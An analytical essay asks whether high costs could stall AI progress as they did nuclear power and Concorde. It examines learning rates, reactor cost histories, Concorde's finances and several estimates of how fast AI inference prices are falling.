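# Nuclear power, Concorde and AI: could costs stall AI progress?

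## The argument from falling costs and the terms it uses

Nuclear power and supersonic passenger flight are common examples of technologies that worked and then stopped spreading. Reactors still supply about a fifth of US electricity, but US utilities went decades without starting a new one. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that halved the flight time between Europe and the United States, retired in 2003. By November 2026, Boom Supersonic, a US company trying to build a successor, had got as far as running the core of a prototype engine (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). High cost played a large part in both histories. The most advanced AI systems are also very expensive, so some writers ask whether AI could stall in the same way. A common reply is that it could not, because AI keeps getting cheaper.

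### Two writers who draw the comparison

Jeffrey Heninger compares AI with nuclear reactors in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plant until 2023. The listener would probably guess that there had been a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, then three years old, instead kept tightening its rules until new plants no longer made economic sense, while the rest of the economy went on growing. He admits in a footnote that the dates make the example look a little stronger than it is, since builders started one plant in 1978 and in 2023 completed another that they had begun in 2013.

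Heninger mainly wants to show that society could halt AI without becoming a dystopia, so he has to explain why research would not simply move abroad. US rules applied only to US plants, yet the countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, that such clusters are hard to create, and that other countries find it much easier to copy a finished technology than to invent one. He concedes that AI may differ, because researchers can work remotely, software is easy to move across borders, and simple economic models suggest that powerful AI would greatly benefit whoever adopted it. He answers that policymakers do not know AI would bring these benefits. They have only been told so, and promoters of other technologies made similar promises. That is a decent explanation of why a government might give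 up a profitable technology, but it does not explain why investors would, and the reply from falling costs is mostly about investors and buyers.

Ewan Morrison (2025), a novelist writing in the online magazine UnHerd, lists a wider range of abandoned technologies, including human cloning, leaded petrol, Concorde and London's electric taxis of 1897, which their operators scrapped within two years because of high costs and frequent breakdowns. He writes that many technologies "proved to be either too expensive or too dangerous to continue producing", but he does not say which cause applies to each. For Concorde, he mentions the fatal crash but not the fares. On AI, he argues that subscription income in mid-2025 was tiny beside the estimated $600 billion that investors had put in. He also called language models a technical dead end. Later progress has not borne that out, but his financial argument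 does not depend on it.

### The reply, in premises

The reply to these comparisons runs as follows.

1. Nuclear power and supersonic travel stalled because each unit, whether a reactor or a seat across the Atlantic, cost more than enough buyers would pay.
2. The cost of AI is falling fast.
3. So AI cannot stall for the reason that those technologies did.

Some defenders hold a stronger version of the historical premise, that the stalled technologies never offered much economic gain. Nuclear electricity was not ten times cheaper than electricity from gas, and a flying car's fuel costs more than most passengers' time is worth. By contrast, employers would weigh the cost of an AI system that does a paid job against a worker's wage.

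The premise that AI's costs are falling has wide support. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* lists rapid cost decreases among the differences between AI and earlier technology booms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the falling cost is the same kind of cost that stopped the reactors, and only if it keeps falling. The conclusion also depends on what buyers get for their money, since a cheap product can still fail to sell. Checking these conditions requires a way to measure falling costs and clarity about which cost is meant.

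### Learning rates

A cost curve is the path of a product's cost over time, or as producers build more of it. The standard measure of its slope is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The idea goes back to Wright's work on aircraft manufacture in the 1930s. As Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, recount, he noticed that whenever the total number of planes built had doubled, the labour needed for one more plane had fallen by 20%. The usual formula is

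C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is the number of units built so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of the latest one, and b is a constant that analysts estimate from past data. Replacing x with 2x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was. Each doubling therefore removes the same fraction of the cost, 1 − 2^(−b), and that fraction is the learning rate. The formula is still in everyday use: *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies it to magnets and lasers for fusion plants.

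With a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100 million, the second costs $80 million, the fourth $64 million and the eighth about $51 million. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs about $11 million.

In negative learning, b is below zero and unit cost rises as producers build more. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for reactors in seven countries and got 24% for the industry's early years and −23% after a reversal that began in the late 1960s. At −23%, if the first unit costs $100 million, the second costs $123 million, the fourth about $151 million and the eighth about $186 million.

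Lang's two figures pose a problem for the argument from falling costs because, by his numbers, nuclear power's costs also fell quickly at first and then stopped doing so. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, dispute the relevance of the early figure. They object that the first demonstration reactors were so small and so different from later ones that we can learn little about modern plants from the early reactors' falling costs.

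Negative learning is also not a fixed property of reactors. Lang's data came from a study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes as a history of 349 reactors. They argue that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. They concluded that nuclear power has "no single or intrinsic learning rate" and that costs appeared to depend on regional, historical and institutional factors. Koomey and colleagues reject much else in the study but agree that reactors have no single worldwide cost trend.

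Two features of learning rates matter for a comparison with AI. First, the formula describes a correlation. Ouassou and colleagues point out that a curve with only one factor attributes all savings to production, including any that came from research spending. Second, some parts of a product may not get cheaper at all, and those parts eventually make up most of its cost. If only half of the first unit's $100 million in the 20% example can fall with learning, a unit still costs about $55 million after ten doublings, instead of $11 million.

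The third is the unit of measurement. A learning rate is the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, while people usually quote AI price falls per year. If the price of a given level of AI fell tenfold in a year while cumulative use grew tenfold, the learning rate would be 50%. If cumulative use grew a thousandfold, the same price fall would give a learning rate of only about 21%. So comparing an annual price fall for AI with a learning rate for reactors doesn't show which technology has the higher learning rate.

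### Training, inference, tokens and overnight cost

Training means building a model from large amounts of data, and the developer pays for it once. As with building a power plant, most of the money is spent before the first sale. Inference means running the finished model, which costs money at every use. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and developers measure and price the use of their models in tokens.

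Reactor costs are usually compared using the overnight construction cost, which is what a plant would cost if its builders could finish it in a single night. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* explains that the figure covers engineering, procurement, construction and other owner's costs, but excludes financing costs during the project. A plant with $6 billion of such costs has the same overnight cost whether it takes five years or fifteen to build, though its owner pays far more interest if it takes fifteen. Koomey and colleagues consider the measure misleading because it leaves out the effect of long construction times, which are a large part of what makes reactors a risky investment.

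### Three different costs of AI

Whether the cost of AI is falling depends on which cost is meant. Fixed-capability cost is the price of reaching a set level of performance with an AI system, such as answering a customer's question as well as a good model did two years ago. Frontier cost is the cost of training or running the most capable current systems. Total spending is everything the industry spends, so it depends on how much people use AI as well as on prices.

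These can move in opposite directions, as they do in this hypothetical laboratory. It sells one kind of task, always at the same quality, and trains one new frontier model a year. Each year, the cost of running a task falls by three quarters, customers buy eight times as many tasks, and the new model costs three times as much to train as the last.

| Year | Cost of running one task | Tasks sold | Cost of running all tasks | Cost of training the new model | Total spending |
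|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 20 million | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | $25 | 160 million | $4 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 3 | $6.25 | 1.28 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion | $17 billion |
| 4 | $1.56 | 10.24 billion | $16 billion | $27 billion | $43 billion |

By the fourth year, the customer's task costs 98% less to run, the newest model costs 27 times as much to train, and total spending is about 14 times as high.

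Suppose that the laboratory charges twice what a task costs to run, so that its margin on sales equals its running costs. The margin covers training in the first two years but falls $1 billion short in the third and $11 billion short in the fourth. Outside investors then have to cover the difference, or the laboratory cannot build the next model. If customers instead bought twelve times as many tasks each year, the margin would triple annually, as fast as the training bill, and the laboratory could pay for training itself every year. The price of a task falls equally fast in both cases, so whether the laboratory can pay its own way depends on whether its income from customers grows as fast as frontier cost.

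Altman's essay covers all three costs, so it is a better guide to the argument than the single price figure people tend to quote from it. He writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the frontier cost: if one step takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. He expects investment to keep growing exponentially anyway, because he also claims that the social and economic value of each further step rises faster than exponentially. Falling prices support his case by increasing use, but it depends mainly on this claim about value. An investor who doubts the claim could accept his price figures and still stop investing.

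### What counts as an economics-driven stall

An economics-driven stall is a slowdown or halt in progress that happens because investors or buyers will no longer pay for the next step, not because physics or law prevents it. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) describes how this might happen. If AI companies cannot offer customers very large gains in productivity, customers will not supply the revenue the industry forecasts, and the investment boom will collapse. In such a stall, people would keep using existing models, which might well keep getting cheaper, but nobody would fund a much more capable one.

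No amount of money can overcome a physical limit, such as the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. People sometimes mistake a high price for such a limit. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recalls that doubts about the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the atomic bomb, concerned its expense and not its physics, and the US government paid for it anyway. Whether something is too expensive depends on who is paying and how badly they want it. A legal ban is different from both, since it can stop a project that investors would gladly fund.

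Stalls from all of these causes seem fairly common. In AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), Heninger looked at 11 long records of technical performance and found 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. He identified them by eye, without statistical tests, so the count is rough. His possible explanations include physical limits, regulation and changes in relative costs. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors, for example, stopped improving in 1940 and stayed flat for the remaining 30 years of the record. Heninger suggests that falling fuel prices can weaken the incentive to improve efficiency. If that happened with tractors, progress can stall for economic reasons even when costs aren't rising, because the next improvement is no longer worth its price to buyers.

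In practice the categories overlap. According to Heninger, regulators never banned reactors but raised their cost until utilities stopped ordering them. By the definition above, that is a legal stall that worked through prices, and it would be a weak precedent for investors abandoning AI of their own accord. If reactors became too expensive mainly for other reasons, such as the difficulty of building very large plants on site, they are a much closer precedent. Physical constraints can also work through prices. If every further gain in AI takes ten times the resources, investors may give up long before anyone reaches a hard limit, and that would count as an economics-driven stall.

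## What made nuclear power and Concorde uneconomic

US utilities stopped ordering reactors after construction costs had risen several-fold, whereas Concorde's makers never found enough customers to cover its very large development cost. AI could run into either problem, a rising cost per unit or a fixed cost spread over too few units.

### Reactor costs in seven countries

The 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that rising costs are not inherent in nuclear power. It covers 58% of all reactors ever built, in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, costs rose very fast in the United States, rose much more slowly in many other countries, and fell in South Korea.

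The phrase "negative learning by doing" comes from Arnulf Grubler's 2010 analysis of the French programme. Grubler thought the technology itself drove costs up, because each generation of reactors was larger and more complex than the last, with more backup safety systems and more material per kilowatt. Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus, in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, credit him with the idea that the cost increase is "intrinsic". They object that earlier work had looked mostly at two countries in the 1970s and 1980s.

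*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) gives costs per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, taken from the Lovering data. The table shows these costs alongside the learning rates that Lang calculated from the same data for the periods before and after costs started rising in each country.

| Country | Overnight cost per kilowatt | Learning rate before the turn | Learning rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
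| United States | About $1,000 in the 1960s, up to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979 | 23% | −94% |
| France | Rose modestly within each reactor series, and more at each change of design | 34% | −28% |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 for most plants started by the late 1970s, $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s | 35% | −56% |
| South Korea | $3,527 for the first plant (1972), $1,690 for plants started in 1997, $1,762–2,061 for those started in 2008–2013 | None built | 33% |

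A rate of −94% means that US costs nearly doubled with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. South Korean costs fell by about 3% a year for 25 years and then rose a little. South Korea's learning rate depends heavily on whose capacity is counted, though. Lang's 33% is the fall in costs per doubling of world capacity, which was growing slowly by then. The fall per doubling of South Korea's own capacity, which doubled many more times, is only 12%.

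### What the critics dispute

Koomey, Grubler and a colleague wrote one of the two published critiques of the Lovering study. They reject overnight cost as a measure and the early demonstration plants as evidence, and they also distrust the data. The study's French figures come from a 2012 report by France's national auditor. The critics say this report left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs and cut the interest reported by the state utility from €23 billion to €13 billion. They put the full cost of the French reactors at €106 billion, against €73 billion in the Lovering study. Across the fleet's 66 gigawatts, that is about €1,600 a kilowatt instead of €1,100.

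The Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them. Koomey and colleagues argue that, without South Korea, the study's own graphs show costs rising almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards.

Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues also doubt the Korean case in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a critique written mainly at the University of Sussex. They found that the study's count of Korean reactors varied from 24 to 28, and suspect that the utility supplied estimates for plants it had not yet finished. South Korea's costs fell a long way partly because they started so high. The critics add that recent Korean reactors, at around $2,000 a kilowatt, were no cheaper than reactors started elsewhere in the 1970s for $1,000 to $2,000.

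They also complain that the study ignores overruns, the gap between a plant's promised cost and its final cost. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97% went over budget, and the median overrun was 65%. The average overrun was 117%, compared with 13% for coal, gas and similar plants and 1% for solar farms.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics confuse trends in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. They are right that the two differ. If every reactor cost $4 billion and every builder estimated $2 billion, overruns would be 100% and the cost trend would be flat. But a utility that had to raise the extra $2 billion would still have good reason not to order another reactor. The Breakthrough Institute has since put the cost data online, which addresses a complaint about secrecy, but the Korean figures are no better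 audited than before.

The study shows that the steep rise in US costs was unusual. Its evidence that costs can fall for decades is weaker, because it comes mostly from one country's unaudited accounts.

### Why a long build costs so much

A utility borrows throughout construction, owes interest on the interest, and sells no electricity until the end. If it borrows an equal share of the overnight cost K at the end of each year for T years, at an interest rate r, then on opening day it owes

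(K / T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

If the $6 billion plant in the earlier example is financed at 8% interest and takes five years to build, the utility owes $7.0 billion, 15% of it interest. If the build takes fifteen years, the utility owes $10.9 billion, 45% of it interest.

Pielke reports that US nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely needed 150 to 200. Gilbert and colleagues found in the Lovering study that interest made up an average of 46% of the upfront cost of a US reactor. Long construction times also make the investment riskier, because a utility has to guess more than a decade ahead how much electricity its customers will want.

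### Why US costs rose

Much of the US cost increase came from safety rules that changed while plants were under construction. According to Pielke, the number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it. Regulatory pressure increased after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Reactors under construction at the time that opened later took 2.2 times as long to build as earlier plants, and their median overnight cost, which excludes interest, was 2.8 times as high. The extra money went on physical work and redesign.

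Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), whose findings Pielke summarises, traced 72% of the increase in reactor costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and design review. They linked these costs to falling productivity on building sites, which was partly caused by design changes that the regulator ordered during construction. This supports part of Heninger's account, in which regulators made reactors too expensive to compete.

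Rules were only part of the cause. Four US manufacturers sold dozens of different designs, so builders could carry little experience from one plant to the next. South Korea settled on a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, with a single company designing, building and running every plant. Results varied a great deal even in the worst US years. The owners of St. Lucie-2 in Florida, for example, finished it in six years for about $3,100 a kilowatt. The US industry was also in trouble before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of US project cancellations came before it, when growth in electricity demand was hard to predict and competing technologies were changing fast.

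The newest US reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are better evidence that regulation is not the only problem. They cost about $35 billion for 2,228 megawatts, or $15,700 a kilowatt, of which Pielke counts about $10,800 as overnight cost. The US Department of Energy blamed the overruns on components that failed tests and needed rework, late deliveries of prefabricated sections, too little engineering before construction, and a workforce with no recent experience, since the country had barely built a reactor in 30 years. None of these causes was a change in regulation. The second reactor cost less than the first, so the builders were learning, but with only two reactors they had little chance to use what they learned.

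China has had that chance. Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen (2025), also summarised by Pielke, collected costs for the country's 58 operating reactors. Daya Bay, which Chinese builders started in 1987 with imported French technology, cost about $5,180 a kilowatt, and the latest Hualong One reactors cost about $1,300. The best predictor of a plant's cost was the share of its parts made in China, because Chinese components cost about half as much as imported ones. The Breakthrough Institute's older *Not Dead Yet* gives a higher estimate for Chinese and South Korean reactors completed in 2015, at about $2,300 a kilowatt, or $3,100 with financing. Outsiders find Chinese cost data hard to check, but even the higher estimate is a small fraction of what Vogtle cost.

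France's state utility kept building reactors even as its costs rose, until they supplied most of the country's electricity. Construction stalled most where many separate utilities had to finance plants of many different designs under changing rules, as in the United States. US nuclear power is therefore a better example of buyers giving up on a technology that still works than of a technology with an unavoidable cost problem.

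Koomey and colleagues also argue that mass production has cut costs far more than building bigger plants has. Solar panels and wind turbines get cheaper because factories make huge numbers of them, whereas reactor builders have mostly tried to save money by making each plant larger and assembling it on site. AI chips also come from factories, so the nuclear record is a weak guide to what they will cost.

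### Concorde's development bill

When the British Cabinet approved Concorde in November 1962, the estimated cost of development was £150–170 million. The final cost was over £1,700 million, according to Owen's *Concorde* (2002), and British taxpayers paid about £880 million of it. Part of the increase came from inflation and a devaluation of the pound, and part from changes to the aircraft. Engineers redesigned both the airframe and the engines several times, and dropped a medium-range version in 1966. The engine was also meant for a British military jet, and when the government cancelled the jet in 1965, the Concorde programme had to pay the whole cost of developing the engine.

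An ordinary investor might have pulled out of Concorde. The British government wanted to in 1964, but its treaty with France had no points at which either side could withdraw, and its lawyers warned that the French could take legal action.

Development is a fixed cost, so each aircraft's share is the total divided by the number of aircraft. In 1962, ministers heard estimates of roughly 150 to 170 sales. At £160 million for 160 aircraft, the share would have been £1 million each. The makers built 16 production aircraft, of which 14 entered airline service, and the share for each of those 14 was about £121 million. The higher development cost multiplied the share by about 11, and the smaller fleet multiplied it by about 11 again. A forecast of 350 aircraft is also often quoted. Compared with that forecast, the small fleet would have multiplied each aircraft's share by 25 even if development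 had stayed on budget.

Selling more Concordes would have solved the problem only if each aircraft had sold for more than it cost to build. Production is commonly reported to have cost about £654 million and brought in about £278 million, so the makers lost money on manufacturing too. A longer production run would have lowered the cost per aircraft, but it is hard to say by how much.

Concorde was also expensive to fly. Half of its 400,000-pound gross weight was fuel and only 25,000 pounds was passengers and cargo, so it carried eight pounds of fuel for every pound of payload. A wide-body jet such as the Boeing 747 could carry each passenger roughly three times as far on the same amount of fuel.

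Even so, British Airways and Air France eventually made money on Concorde, because each had received seven of the aircraft, in effect as gifts. In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off the capital cost in return for 80% of any future surplus, but there was none. In 1984 the airline paid £16.5 million for the spare parts, took over the continuing support costs from the government, and kept whatever it earned from then on. By the late 1990s, Owen writes, both airlines were making an operating profit at premium fares.

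Concorde could therefore cover its running costs but could never have repaid its development costs, let alone paid for a successor. It is a clear case of progress stalling for economic reasons.

### How much the 1973 ban mattered

Concorde's defenders often blame the US ban on supersonic flight over land, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 1973. Aerospace America traces the ban to public complaints about noise and damage from military test flights. The FAA said it acted because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, the thunder-like noise heard on the ground along a supersonic aircraft's path.

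The order of events counts against the ban as the main cause. By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved 74 Concordes, but these reservations only held places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards of the British Aircraft Corporation called them "phoney orders". The United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971. In January 1973, Pan American said it would not take up its Concorde options, and the rest of the market collapsed. The ban followed that spring and the oil shock in October. Neither could have directly caused Pan American's decision, although airlines had known for some time that a ban was likely and may already have allowed for it.

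The transatlantic routes are a better test because the ban did not affect them. London and Paris to New York should have been Concorde's best market, and they became its only lasting year-round scheduled routes. They supported 14 aircraft that the airlines had got almost for nothing. Overland routes such as New York to Los Angeles would have added some customers, but they would not have cut the fuel bill, and they seem unlikely to have produced the hundred or more extra sales that the original plan needed. The ban probably shrank an already small market, and the oil shock then raised the running costs of an aircraft that most airlines had already turned down.

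In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA proposes to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land for aircraft whose boom has a pressure at the ground of 0.11 pounds per square foot or less. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, so the new rule would not have let it fly supersonically across the United States. The FAA is relying on newer techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground at all.

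The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 2 July 2026, and the public had until 17 August to comment, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens (2026). A week after comments closed, the FAA adopted an exemption that could speed up environmental review of supersonic test flights, as DLA Piper's *FAA adopts Air Force categorical exclusion for high-altitude supersonic flight testing* (2026) reports. The FAA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. A presidential order gives the agency until June 2027 to finish its noise standards.

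## The case that falling AI costs rule out an economic stall

Buyers who find AI too expensive today can gain a lot by waiting. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argued in a review of its 2025 work that if price trends hold, anything AI can do today will soon be very cheap. Waiting did not help travellers who found Concorde's fare too high, because the plane burned about as much fuel per passenger in its last year of service as in its first.

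Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Suppose the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does it for $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the fastest rate in his range, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A few firms might pay $50,000, but the market is far larger at $500, which is probably less than a good programmer costs for a day.

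So on this view, it matters little that few customers can afford a new capability when it first appears. They also don't have to settle for an old model to save money. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) points out that newer models both outperform older ones and cost less to run at any given level of performance. The argument would hold even in a funding crisis, because better chips would keep making existing models cheaper to run. By contrast, a US utility that decided in 1970 to wait ten years for a cheaper reactor would have found a much more expensive one.

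### How Epoch AI measured the fall

The best-known measurement is Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, from March 2025. The researchers worked as follows.

1. They chose a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, and a score on it. They used six benchmarks, and each record score became a threshold to follow.
2. They went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it. The price was an average per million tokens, with the text a model reads counting three times as heavily as the text it writes.
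3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time, ln P(t) = a − b·t, where P(t) is the lowest price after t years. The price then falls by a factor of e^b each year.

One of their thresholds was the score of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. Six models in turn set a new lowest price for reaching that score.

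| Model | Release | Score | Listed price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

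The listed price fell about 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. The fitted line falls faster, about 40-fold a year, because it starts above the first price and ends below the last. Neither rate describes the path well, because most of the fall came in the six months to May 2024, and the price dropped by one cent over the next seven months. The threshold was also low, since guessing at random among GPQA's four options would score 25%.

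Across all benchmarks and thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls all began after January 2024, so Epoch AI warned that they might not last. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models use so many tokens that their price per token understates the cost of using them.

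### More cautious estimates

In *The Price of Progress*, which first appeared in November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) got round this problem by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which let them include reasoning models. Among models that offered the best value when they came out, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on a set of competition maths problems. They summarise this as 5- to 10-fold a year. They also had many more models per benchmark and covered a later period, April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out any unusually fast falls when the market was new.

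Their evidence is weakest for the work closest to a paid job. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, they estimate from only 13 prices that the cost fell 4.7-fold a year. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, and any factor below 1 would mean that the cost rose.

Denain also puts the fall at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. He says Epoch AI's 2025 figures are not ideal evidence, because they exclude reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning models to the tests. His own example is from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months, or about 5-fold a year.

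Epoch AI's newest study is broader. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. (They call it o3, but the model OpenAI released that month was o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

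The cost in that example fell much faster than average, partly because the capability was new. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first, but that the rate is only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with prices falling 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

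*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, using a price index built from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Roodman follows only the cheapest model at each level, while most of the models in Zhu's index are not the cheapest, which probably explains much of the gap between their estimates. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their GPQA estimate also dropped, from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. Buyers therefore have to switch models to get the fastest savings. Zhu found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year.

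*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also found slow price falls, but it did not hold quality fixed. It sorted models into tiers by price and estimated how long the typical token price in each tier took to halve: 1.1 years in the economy tier (under $0.50 per million input tokens), 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.6 years in the flagship tier (over $5). A flagship model whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the tier, so the cut doesn't count towards the flagship trend, while better models keep arriving at flagship prices. Someone who tracked only laptops priced above $1,000 would likewise find that laptops never get much cheaper. The trends also fit the data poorly, as time explains 3% of the variation in flagship prices and no more than 31% in any tier.

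The table applies the estimates that do hold quality fixed to Denain's $50,000 job.

| Estimate | What it prices | Annual fall | Cost of the job after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 50-fold (median) | $20 |
| Roodman, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | About $300 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a whole benchmark on the best-value models | 5- to 10-fold | $500 to $2,000 |
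| Zhu | Tokens from all models, adjusted for quality | About 2-fold | About $11,600 |

I would put most weight on the two middle rows, because they include all the tokens a model uses and show what a careful buyer could pay.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to split the decline into parts. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If other models' prices fall faster, the difference suggests shrinking profit margins. The researchers also divided out the falling price of hardware and credited the rest to algorithms. The table shows the split that their published rates imply, as factors that multiply together.

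| Benchmark | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition | Total annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 5.3-fold |
| Competition maths | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 11.7-fold |

**Chips.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. The longer-term growth rate is similar. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. If chips were the only source of savings, though, the cost of Denain's $50,000 job would take almost six years to fall to $5,000.

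The cost of memory could slow the fall in AI costs. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about $20 billion of the increase to memory. Part of that may reflect more memory per chip rather than higher prices. But even if every other component became free, a chip's components would cost only 37% less at the current cost of memory. Competition could also lower chip prices by reducing Nvidia's high profit margin, but only until that margin is gone.

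**Algorithms and smaller models.** The "algorithms" in the table include better training data, more efficient software and smaller models. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate the outputs of a larger one. They can also use only part of a model for each token. Du cites a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, which cuts the computation 18-fold. A second cut of that size would leave about 2 billion parameters in use.

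Denain thinks that below some size, a model is probably too small to have strong general abilities, however well its developers distil it. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters will fall by over 90% between 2025 and 2030. This gives a rough idea of how fast costs would fall without shrinking models, and a 90% fall is only about 1.6-fold a year. Distillation also requires a strong existing model. If developers stopped training new frontier models, they could keep distilling the existing ones for a while, but the savings from distillation would probably shrink.

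**Competition.** In Du's data, prices began falling faster around May 2024, when OpenAI launched a cheaper model at GPT-4's level and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Rivals still arrive quickly, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Competition benefits buyers of any existing capability, but it is also the source of savings most certain to run out, because sellers cannot keep cutting prices once they reach the cost of running the model.

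### Whether the measured prices are real

Developers may train models on benchmark questions by accident, or tune them to do well on a known test. Cheap models then look better than they are, and the measured price of a capability falls faster than the true price. When Zhu removed the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds the size of the measured fall. Denain adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A cheap model might therefore fail more often on unfamiliar work than an expensive one with the same score.

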